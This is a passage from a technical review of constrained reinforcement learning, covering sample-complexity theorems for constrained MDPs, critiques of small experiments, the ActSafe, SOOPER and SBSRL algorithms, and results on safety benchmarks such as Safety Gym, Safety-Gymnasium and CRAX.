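Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, extend the simulator results to this setting. The relaxed goal takes about $d_\phi^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples and the strict goal about $d_\phi^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. With ten features and the other values as before, these come to about $10^8$ and $10^{12}$ samples, regardless of the number of states. The relaxed bound is within a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible for ordinary linear MDPs. For the strict bound, Liu, Yang and Vaswani only conjecture that the dependence on $d_\phi$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ is optimal.

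Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extend the zero-violation result to linear CMDPs. Their agent learns from ordinary episodes and, with high probability, keeps the expected cost of every policy it runs within a single limit, while regret grows like $\sqrt K$. The linear program of Liu, Zhou and colleagues would be too large in this setting, and an earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs needed computing time of order $K^H$ and did not keep every episode safe. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues replace the program with a bisection search over one number, $\lambda$, which is the weight the agent gives to pessimistic safety when it chooses actions. The search looks for a small $\lambda$ at which the resulting policy passes the pessimistic test. If no permitted $\lambda$ passes, the agent falls back on a strictly safe policy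 it was given at the start.

In some episodes, the agent is too unsure of this safe policy to explore. The number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with $K$, but the logarithmic term is multiplied by $d_\phi^3H^4/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is now the safe policy's slack. With ten features, ten steps and a slack of 0.1, this factor is $10^9$.

### What the theorems assume

The table lists what each guarantee requires. "Episodes" means the agent learns the transitions by acting, and "simulator" means it can request a sample for any state and action.

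| Result | States | Source of data | Slater margin | Safe starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | Finite, few | Episodes | Not needed | No |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | Finite, few | Episodes | Must exist | No |
| Müller and colleagues | Finite, few | Episodes | Theorem's settings depend on it | No |
| Stradi and colleagues | Finite, few | Episodes | Designer supplies it | No |
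| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, zero violation | Finite, few | Episodes | Slack of the safe policy | Yes |
| Vaswani and colleagues | Finite, few | Simulator | Strict goal only; can be estimated | No |
| Liu, Li and Yang | Finite, few | Episodes | Strict goal only; designer supplies it | No |
| Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues | Finite, few | Episodes | Must exist | No |
| Liu, Yang and Vaswani | Any number, known linear features | Simulator | Designer supplies it | No |
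| Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues | Very many, known linear features | Episodes | Slack of the safe policy | Yes |

The assumption about states is the first to fail for an agent with a neural network. In the tabular algorithms, the error margin for an action shrinks as the agent tries it more often in exactly the same state. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its counts stay at zero or one and the margins never shrink. The theorems for linear features don't cover such an agent either, because they require features that are fixed and correct before training starts, whereas a network learns its features during training. Wei and colleagues built a version of Triple-Q with neural networks, but their theorem covers only the tabular version.

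The simulator assumption can hold for training in software, where a program can reset the robot to any position, but not for training on a physical robot. A policy that is safe in the simulator is safe in reality only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

A Slater margin is a property of the task and doesn't depend on how the agent represents its policy, but the network must be able to represent some policy with that slack. A designer can get a lower estimate of the margin by measuring the constraint costs of a cautious controller.

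A safe starting policy is also realistic in many applications. For example, a factory may already have a slow, hand-written controller for its robot arm. But the zero-violation algorithms use that policy only as a base for testing others, and before trying each new policy they need an upper bound on its cost that is correct with high probability. They can compute such bounds from visit counts or known linear features. A neural network's estimate of future cost has no comparable guarantee, so an agent that knows its starting policy is safe may still be unable to prove that the next one is.

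## The argument that methods were shown only in small experiments

Most theorems about learning from scratch cover problems with few states, and the experiments published with them are often just as small. Critics use this against the field as a whole. They argue that researchers tested the methods that have guarantees only on tiny problems or not at all, and that success on such problems is weak evidence about a neural network that controls a machine with many joints. If they are right, there is less evidence that constrained methods provide safety than the number of papers suggests.

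Papers that propose new algorithms make parts of this argument. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, methods with safety guarantees "often struggle to scale to complex, general-purpose tasks", while methods that do scale typically fail to keep the agent safe as it learns. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds that algorithms which keep an explicit set of safe policies can handle only simple policies with few parameters, such as PID controllers. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects that existing methods replace an intractable worst-case calculation with heuristics and so lose their guarantees. Each paper introduces an algorithm meant to close the gap, which gives its authors some reason to describe the gap as wide.

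### What four theory papers tested

The table lists the experiments in four papers whose main contribution is a theorem about CMDPs. These papers illustrate the pattern, but they are too few and were not chosen randomly, so they cannot show how common it is.

| Paper | Test problem | States | Actions | Repetitions | True model given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | Two 3×3 grids | 9 | 4 | 25 | No |
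| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | 5×5 grid | 25 | 4 | 25 | No |
| Jain and colleagues | 5×5 grid | 25 | 4 | 5 | Yes, then no |
| Jain and colleagues | Cartpole | Continuous | 2 | 5 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Random CMDP | 20 | 10 | One CMDP | Exact values, then samples |
| Liu and colleagues | Acrobot | Continuous | 3 | 10 | No |
| Xu and colleagues (CRPO) | Cartpole, Acrobot | Continuous | 2 and 3 | 10 | No |

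*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) proves how many samples two algorithms need in an unknown CMDP. In its grid experiments, the agent has to reach a goal square either with a limited number of moves to the right or without ever entering a "bad" square. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Jain, Vaswani and colleagues, 2022) introduces Coin-Betting Politex (CBP), a Lagrangian method designed to need little tuning, with update rules taken from the theory of betting on coin flips. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces PMD-PD, a Lagrangian method whose average errors shrink like $\log T/T$ over $T$ iterations instead of $1/\sqrt T$. The same team also proved the zero-violation result for agents with a safe starting policy.

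The criticism that the experiments were small is fair for these papers. The largest problem with a finite set of states has 25, and the continuous problems are beginner tasks. But the criticism doesn't apply to every paper with a theorem. The papers on CPO and C-TRPO report tests on simulated robots, although their guarantees barely apply to the code used in those tests.

Small tests matter most where a paper draws practical conclusions from them. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues found that the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints, and suggest that the approach "may be easily utilized in real systems" such as power grids, which can have many constraints. Each of their experiments has one constraint, so the experiments test neither the growth rate nor the approach's practicality in such systems. They warn that their limits apply to averages, and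 that a system could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states, which might be unacceptable in a power grid.

Even on these small problems, the experiments did not always run the algorithm analyzed in the theorem. Liu and colleagues prove their rate for particular settings. For the discount factor of 0.8 in their random CMDP, those settings are a policy step size of 0.00125 and, in a run with 1,000 multiplier updates, at least 60 policy steps per update. Their experiment used a step size of 1 and one policy step per update.

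Jain and colleagues changed their algorithm because the analysed version performed badly. That version divides every gradient by the largest value the gradient could take, which is far above the values that occur, so learning is too slow. They replaced the multiplier's update with a heuristic that adapts to the gradients seen so far. This brought back the need to tune a parameter, and avoiding that need was the appeal of the original rule.

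### Does success on a small problem carry over?

Jain et al. and Liu et al. each ran the same algorithms on a small problem and then on a continuous one, which gives a limited check on whether results from small problems hold on continuous ones.

The settings did not carry over. Liu and colleagues used a multiplier step size of 1 on the random CMDP and 0.0005 on Acrobot, the best of six values they tried there. Jain and colleagues compared CBP with CRPO and with gradient descent-ascent, a standard Lagrangian method that changes the policy and the multiplier by fixed step sizes. These were the best settings they found:

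| Algorithm | Setting | Grid | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | Policy step size | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Gradient descent-ascent | Multiplier step size | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| CRPO | Policy step size | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| CRPO | Tolerance for violations | 0 | 10 |

Rewards and costs are on different scales in the two problems, so some change is expected. But tuning a method on the grid would have taught a designer little about how to set it for Cartpole.

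The differences between algorithms only partly carried over. On the grid, CBP approached the optimal return faster than the other two algorithms. On Cartpole, all three met both constraints and earned similar returns at their best settings, but CBP's results varied less when the settings changed. PMD-PD kept more of its advantage. It reached a high return faster than an older Lagrangian method on the random CMDP and earned more on Acrobot, where a neural network represented the policy. CRPO behaved similarly in both kinds of experiment, meeting its limits quickly and improving its return slowly.

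However, Acrobot is only slightly more complex than a tabular problem. A larger increase in complexity can reverse a ranking of methods, as CPO's first author found when moving from the 2017 CPO tasks to Safety Gym.

There is good reason to expect such reversals. Jain and colleagues give their algorithms the true CMDP of the grid, so the algorithms can compute each policy's return and cost exactly, and a table can represent every policy. Only the search for the best policy can go wrong. A robot controlled by a neural network also has to deal with noisy cost estimates, value networks that lag behind the policy, and updates that change behaviour in states the agent has not visited. An algorithm may search well and still handle these problems badly. Success in a small experiment therefore shows that one part of the method works.

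Failure on a small problem is more informative. On the grid, Jain and colleagues found that the results of CRPO and gradient descent-ascent varied widely with their settings, even with the true model and no sampling noise. Gradient descent-ascent also did poorly with the step sizes recommended by its own theory. It is hard to see why either problem would disappear in a larger task with noisier estimates. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Jain and colleagues varied the two step sizes of gradient descent-ascent by factors of 1,000 and 10,000, but CBP's one parameter by a factor of only 500.)

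### What small experiments are good for

An experiment can verify a convergence rate only if the experimenter knows the best possible return, because the rate describes how fast the gap to that return shrinks. A linear program can compute the best return for a problem with 20 states, but nobody knows it for a walking robot, so researchers can only compare algorithms with each other.

Liu and colleagues used this to plot the average shortfall in return against the number of iterations, with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that an error proportional to $1/T^k$ appears as a straight line with slope $-k$. The two older algorithms had slopes of about −0.5, as their $1/\sqrt T$ bounds predict. PMD-PD's slope was between −0.9 and −1, close to the −1 expected from its theorem. At these slopes, cutting the error tenfold takes the older methods 100 times as many iterations and PMD-PD 10 to 13 times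 as many. This is convincing evidence about the rate on that problem, even though the experiment departed from the theorem's settings.

Small problems also let researchers change one thing at a time, as Paternain and colleagues did by merging the squares of their grid. When a benchmark run with a neural network fails, the failure could have many causes.

Experiments can also show a difference between algorithms that doesn't appear in their bounds. One of the two algorithms by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues uses a simulator to try every action equally often in every state, and the other learns from ordinary episodes. The bounds on the number of steps they need grow at essentially the same rate, $|S|^2|A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and an error of $\varepsilon$. In the experiments, the second algorithm did consistently better with fewer samples.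 HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues attribute this to its visiting the important states more often, whereas uniform sampling spends samples on states that a good policy never enters.

Some of these algorithms can't run on problems much larger than the ones they were tested on. Before acting, both algorithms by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues solve a linear program with a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and time step. The 5×5 grid with ten-step episodes requires 25,000 variables, and 10,000 states would require four billion. For such methods, the problem is more serious than a lack of larger experiments, because those experiments would need a different algorithm.

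Small experiments are enough for papers that set out to answer a mathematical question. A proof that the error shrinks like $\log T/T$ doesn't depend on a large experiment. But that also means these papers should not count as evidence that constrained learning keeps machines safe, and the critics are right about how many papers report only small experiments.

### Theorems for continuous problems

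ActSafe, SOOPER (the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*) and SBSRL (the method of Vignola and colleagues) are recent algorithms that have both theorems for continuous states and actions and tests on neural networks. Yarden As and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-wrote all three papers, so the results do not independently confirm one another.

In these algorithms, the agent learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and tracks how uncertain each prediction is. It is pessimistic about cost where the model is uncertain, and it collects data to reduce that uncertainty. The zero-violation algorithms for small CMDPs use the same idea, but with visit counts instead of a model that generalises between similar states.

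For the theorems, the model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function together with an error margin. The margin is narrow near observed points and wide far away from them. To be sure that the margins are correct, all three papers make similar assumptions:

- The next state equals an unknown function $f$ of the state and action plus independent, normally distributed noise.
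- The function $f$ is smooth in a sense that depends on a kernel, the designer's formula for how similar two state-action pairs are. The designer knows an upper limit $B$ on how complicated $f$ can be.
- The agent starts with at least one policy that is known to be safe.

The example of the two unmarked routes showed that the last assumption is unavoidable. The limit $B$ is more troubling because a designer cannot determine it from the data, and if the chosen value is too small, the guarantee fails without warning.

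### ActSafe

ActSafe learns in two phases. In the first, it ignores the reward and keeps a set of policies whose expected cost is within the limit under every plausible model. In each episode, it follows the policy in this set expected to visit the states where the model's predictions are most uncertain. As the model improves, more policies qualify. In the second phase, it picks the policy in the enlarged set with the highest return.

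Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent follows meets the limit on expected cost. They also prove that after enough exploratory episodes, the agent finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach by safe expansion. The number of episodes required grows in proportion to $T^6/\varepsilon^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. Safety Gym episodes have 1,000 steps, so $T^6$ is $10^{18}$, and even with a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 25$, the requirement is more than $10^{15}$ episodes before other factors are included. The Safety Gym experiments lasted about 5,000 episodes. The safety guarantee does not depend on reaching the required number.

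The ActSafe paper calls the algorithm it analyses "difficult to implement" for continuous problems and tests two approximations. The version closer to the theory uses Gaussian processes on two small tasks, in which the agent must keep a pendulum from rotating too fast or keep a cart near the centre of its track. The code replaces the constraint with a large penalty on violations, and the worst plausible model with the worst of a finite number of simulated trajectories. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no cost. A version that used the model's average prediction was unsafe, as was an older exploration method with no safety mechanism. The comparison with the first isolates the effect of pessimism well. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than the other two.

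The large version of ActSafe learns Safety Gym tasks from camera images. It trains a group of neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. The theory would determine the weight on this uncertainty, but in this version the weight is a setting to tune. Across ten seeds, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than CPO and two other image-based methods on every task. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method from the same group, but had a much lower constraint cost. As and colleagues report a single violation of the constraint on three harder tasks, where the agent receives no hints about the direction of the goal.

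These figures leave out the start of training. A network with random weights gives the agent no information about what is safe, so every method was allowed 200,000 steps of data collection (200 full episodes, or 4% of the five million steps) during which safety violations weren't counted. The paper compares this period to initial training under supervision, which is reasonable for some robots. But the theorem guarantees safety from the first episode if the agent starts with a safe policy, and the experiment used this period in place of one.

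### SOOPER: handing control to a cautious policy

SOOPER gives the safe starting policy a permanent role. The designer trains a cautious policy in a simulator or on recorded data, and it stays ready to take over in the middle of an episode. Before each action, the agent computes

$$\Phi = \text{cost so far} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t, a_t),$$

where $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action $a_t$ and then follows the cautious policy. If $\Phi$ is below the limit $d$, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious policy takes control.

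Suppose the limit is 10 and there is no discounting. The agent has incurred a cost of 6, and taking the next action and then switching to the cautious policy would add at most 3. The total of 9 is within the limit, so the agent acts. Later, the agent has incurred a cost of 8 and the estimate is 2.5. The total of 10.5 exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. This works because the agent acts on its own only while switching afterwards would still keep the expected total within the limit.

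The agent improves its policy by practising inside the learned model, where unsafe behaviour harms nobody. A practice episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would still have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover only when it can do better by itself. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, with no multiplier to adjust. The same objective includes a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so SOOPER needs no separate exploration phase.

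*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that, with high probability, the policy in every episode stays within the limit on expected cost, and that the total regret over $N$ episodes grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$. Here $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent can still learn about the dynamics, and the bound is useful only if $\Gamma$ grows very slowly. The regret bound adds to ActSafe's theorem, which does not limit how badly the agent performs during its first phase.

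The safety theorem also specifies how pessimistic $Q$ has to be. Each step's cost must include the model's uncertainty multiplied by

$$\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost per step, $n_s$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the width of the error margins and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $n_s = 4$, $\beta = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 11,900. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds 11.9 to the cost of every step, although no step can really cost more than 1. With these numbers, the cautious policy would take over at the start of every episode until the model became almost perfect. A version that learns in reasonable time presumably needs a much smaller multiplier, which the theorem does not cover.

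The tested version follows the analysed procedure closely but replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. It also learns the reward and cost functions, and improves the policy by a fixed number of gradient steps instead of solving for the best policy. The authors found in experiments that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were reliable on the tasks they tested.

The experiments tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including some from Safety Gym, with five seeds each. The cautious policies came from simulators with deliberately wrong dynamics. The experiments compared SOOPER with CRPO, with a standard Lagrangian method, and with SAILR, an older algorithm that also hands over to a backup policy. All of them started from the same cautious policy. The safety measure was the highest cost at any point in training, averaged over 128 episodes at a time, which is the right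 measure for safe exploration. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and its final return matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when learning to swing up a pole from small greyscale images, and when its cautious policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second. The car started from a policy trained in a simulator and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. In five repetitions, it kept its average cost within the limit throughout training and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward. No theorem covers this result, because the model was a neural ensemble and because delays in the motors and sensors make the car's next position depend on earlier commands as well as the present one,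 which conflicts with the assumption about noise. The test is still much better evidence for the approach than another grid experiment would have been, because the car had to learn safely under conditions that the designers did not control.

### SBSRL: checking a policy against many sampled models

The earlier algorithms, ActSafe and SOOPER, have to consider the worst plausible model. Nobody can compute that exactly for a continuous problem, so they add a penalty for uncertainty instead. Vignola and colleagues argue that such penalties can make the agent too cautious, and that bonuses for exploration need careful tuning. Their algorithm samples a finite number of models from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened cost limit under each. If one of the sampled models is close enough to reality, a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in reality.

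SBSRL also turns exploration into a constraint. The agent must collect a minimum amount of information in each episode, and if the policy with the highest predicted return already does so, the agent follows it.

The proofs apply directly to this sampling procedure. With high probability, every policy meets the limit during learning, and the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. In addition to the shared assumptions, the safe starting policy needs some slack under every initially plausible model. The theorem also requires enough sampled models $M$ to make it likely that one of them is within $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere:

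$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-n_s(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of its average everywhere. If $B = 2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)} = 0.05$, so that $\phi(\zeta)$ is about 3, a system with one state variable needs about 440 sampled models. A system with two needs 66,000, and one with four, such as the simple cart with a pole, needs 1.5 billion.

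Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this worst-case number can be large, but observe that far fewer samples are enough in practice. A run with fewer samples uses the analysed procedure but loses the formal guarantee. They tested the method with Gaussian processes, then with neural ensembles on the Safety Gym and RWRL benchmarks, and report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on a physical robot. The networks in an ensemble are not random draws from a Gaussian process, so the formula for $M$ does not give the number of networks needed.

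## What the shared benchmarks found

Many of the experiments described so far used tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, or from its successor. A shared benchmark fixes the tasks and the costs, so researchers can compare methods first tested on different problems. It also partly addresses the complaint about small experiments, because these robots have too many states to list.

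### How to score safety

Ray and colleagues record three numbers for each training run in Safety Gym:

- the average return of the final policy
- the average total cost per episode of the final policy, which should not exceed the limit
- the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps

Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, so a run whose average episode stayed within the limit has a cost rate of 0.025 or less. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the limit at the end of training below every agent that stays within it.

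A run's cost rate over training and the cost of its final policy can lead to different conclusions about safety. Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode and three runs each last 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Run A has a cost of 25 in every episode. Run B has a cost of 100 in each of the first 2,500 episodes and none afterwards. Both have a cost rate of 0.025 per step and end with a feasible policy, although B spent a quarter of its training at four times the limit. Run C has no cost until the last 100 episodes, which cost 100 each. Its cost rate is only 0.001, but its final policy is unsafe. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost oscillates wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can have a low cost rate despite a bad start.

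None of the three numbers depends on how unsafe steps are spread within an episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed a metric that distinguishes one prolonged violation from many brief ones, called "expected maximum consecutive cost steps" (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They keep the highest value in each batch of training data, then average over the worst tenth of batches within each third of training. An agent that stays in a forbidden zone for eight consecutive steps of a 50-step episode gets 0.16 for that episode, while one that enters for only three steps at a time gets 0.06, even if their total costs are equal.

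The table shows the results for a task in which a simple robot must move in a circle without leaving a permitted strip. SAC-Lag is a Lagrangian method built on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored data. WCSAC is a variant that constrains the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Method | EMCC, last third of training | Cost rate | Final cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
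| SAC-Lag | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182 |
| WCSAC | 0.64 | 0.18 | 93 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.58 | 0.17 | 75 |
| CPO | 0.29 | 0.05 | 13 |

SAC-Lag has about twice the cost rate and final cost of WCSAC, but its longest violations are a third as long. Which agent is safer depends on the application. For example, ten separate one-second exposures to a heat source may not harm a robot that ten continuous seconds would destroy.

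Eckel and colleagues emphasise a different pair, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lag, but that comparison is unfair because a batch contained 20 episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian and one for SAC-Lag, and the highest value among 20 episodes tends to be larger than the value from a single one. A bad policy can also score well on the metric. On two levels of a small test task with a limit of 5, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to walk straight through the forbidden zone, which took nine steps out of 50. Its late EMCC was the lowest of all five methods, at 0.18 and 0.19, while a method that ended with zero cost scored between 0.56 and 0.57. Eckel and colleagues therefore read the metric together with the cost curve. All their results are averages over three seeds.

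### Safety Gym

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point turns and drives in a plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is a quadruped with 12 controls. In Goal the robot goes to a series of targets, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Each of the nine combinations has a version without hazards, for debugging, and two constrained versions, which gives 18 constrained environments. The second constrained version is much more crowded than the first.

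The dangers include circles on the floor that the robot must not enter, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Every step with at least one unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, whichever danger is involved. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path.

Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds per task and settings they had tuned by hand. They warn that results from this tuning do not show the best each algorithm could do. To average over tasks, they divided each return by that of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. They scaled violations so that 0 means meeting the limit and 1 means exceeding it by as much as PPO does.

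| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The two Lagrangian methods, which learn a penalty weight during training, nearly met the cost limit but earned at most a third of PPO's return. CPO, which predicts how each update will affect the cost before making it, kept most of PPO's return, but its cost exceeded the limit by more than half as much as PPO's did. Under the ranking rule above, CPO's higher return does not improve its ranking.

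The averages hide large differences between robots. Each cell gives return and violation.

| Method | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.0 / 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
| CPO | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

Without constraints, the quadruped learned to walk and earned high returns. With a Lagrangian method, it met the limit but made almost no progress on the task. A robot that barely moves rarely enters a hazard, so a low violation score alone is weak evidence that a method has learned to do a task safely. CPO's quadruped violated the limit slightly more than PPO's and earned about half the return. Crowding had a similar effect on the Lagrangian methods. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.354 to 0.126 between the easier and the harder constrained tasks.

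### How firm is CPO's reversal?

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that these results contradict those of 2017, when CPO kept to its cost limit more closely than a Lagrangian method did. However, the 2017 experiments trained both methods on a shaped cost, meant to make up for approximation errors, and Ray and colleagues omitted the shaping in 2019. Their results therefore show that CPO's update rule is not enough by itself to keep to the limit on these tasks, but not how CPO would have done with the shaped cost.

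Later evidence shows that results also depend on how an algorithm is implemented. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark and published SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. To check the library, they ran the same algorithms in older code bases, including the one OpenAI had released with Safety Gym. The table gives CPO's return relative to PPO's, then its cost as a multiple of the limit.

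| Task | SafePO | OpenAI's code | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 0.08 / 1.75 | 0.34 / 3.65 | −0.06 / 3.30 |
| Car, Goal | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.46 / 1.25 |
| Point, Button | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.03 / 3.25 |
| Point, Goal | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.28 / 2.05 |

CPO breaks the limit on all four tasks in all three code bases, which supports the 2019 finding. But the size of the violation varies. On Point Goal, CPO exceeds the limit by 10% in one implementation and by about 100% in the other two. PPO-Lagrangian's results can depend just as much on the implementation. On a task where a humanoid must keep its running speed below a threshold, PPO-Lagrangian meets the limit in both SafePO and OpenAI's code, but its return is 72% of PPO's in SafePO and 7% in OpenAI's code.

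Ji and colleagues also compared eight constrained methods on 20 navigation tasks. Average cost met the limit on 14 tasks for PPO-Lagrangian, nine for its PID-controlled version, eight each for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, and seven for FOCOPS. CPO therefore met the limit as often as TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses the same trust-region steps, but it exceeded the limit by more. Averaged over the 20 tasks, with zero for tasks within the limit, the excess was 57% of the limit for CPO, 35% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 23% for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods on this measure, as it did in 2019, but the gap is far smaller than the 2019 figures of 0.593 and 0.018 suggest, even allowing for the different scale.

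The quadruped, Doggo, also did better on some tasks. On Doggo Push, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.53 of PPO's return while staying within the cost limit, and CPO reached 0.46 with zero constraint cost. On Doggo Button, no constrained method earned more than 0.06 of PPO's return.

The six velocity tasks, which only require the agent to stay below a speed, were much easier, so doing well on them alone is weak evidence for a method. On these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. Ji and colleagues' results include some violations of the limit, although they write that all the methods stayed within it. The largest violation was by TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid, at 2.38 times the limit.

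### More robots, images and industrial problems

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also made methods easier to compare by giving them all the same TRPO base, the same network with two layers of 64 units, and the same training procedure, so that only the safety mechanism differs. The suite adds drones and robot arms, and tasks such as chasing and defending. It covers only algorithms that learn from fresh data and without a model of the environment.

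HASARD (2025) is built on ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, and the agent sees only the game's images. Most of the scores above come from agents that are directly given sensor readings, such as the distance to each kind of object, which real robots have to work out from camera images.

SafeOR-Gym, also from 2025, has nine tasks from operations research, the field where CMDPs began. The tasks involve planning and scheduling, and often combine yes-or-no decisions with continuous quantities. SafeOR-Gym found that existing algorithms could handle some of the tasks, while others exposed basic weaknesses. An algorithm's success on driving and walking robots should not be taken as evidence that it will work for a chemical plant or a power grid.

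### CRAX

The largest recent comparison uses CRAX (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs simulated robots on a graphics processor. Its measured peak speeds were 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark. The full evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 combinations. Some tasks resemble those in Safety Gym, while others are new, such as walking under a low ceiling or walking with six legs while keeping at least two off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds, 50 times as many steps as Point and Car had in Safety Gym. They call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25, and a method wins a combination if its policy gets the most reward among the safe policies.

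The last column below is an additional calculation from their published averages. It counts a policy as safe up to a cost of 27.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Safe, cost below 25 | Safe, cost up to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% | 25% |
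| P3O | 8 | 71% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 88% |

Methods that aim for a cost of exactly 25 land slightly above it about as often as slightly below, so the official safe rate partly depends on luck. PPO-Lagrangian's only failure was a cost of 25.3. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 against 34.3) but lost because its cost was 25.1 rather than 24.9, a difference that would hardly matter to a designer.

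The tolerance does not help the fixed penalty, which misses the cost limit by tens or hundreds. This method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1 on every task. At the easiest level, it gave a cost of 1.0 for the running humanoid and 150.8 for the robot pushing a block. The same weight was far too strict for the humanoid and far too weak for the robot, as expected from the argument for constraints. Tomilin and colleagues did not search for a good weight on each task, so the result is evidence against reusing one weight across tasks, but it doesn't show how well a tuned weight would do.

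P3O, which adds a penalty only above the limit, had the most wins. But Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training for four methods, and P3O violated the limit more than FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian. On the running humanoid, its average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. The PID version violated the limit less than plain PPO-Lagrangian wherever either of them violated it. A table of final results doesn't show violations during training, which may be the most important comparison for a robot that learns in a factory.

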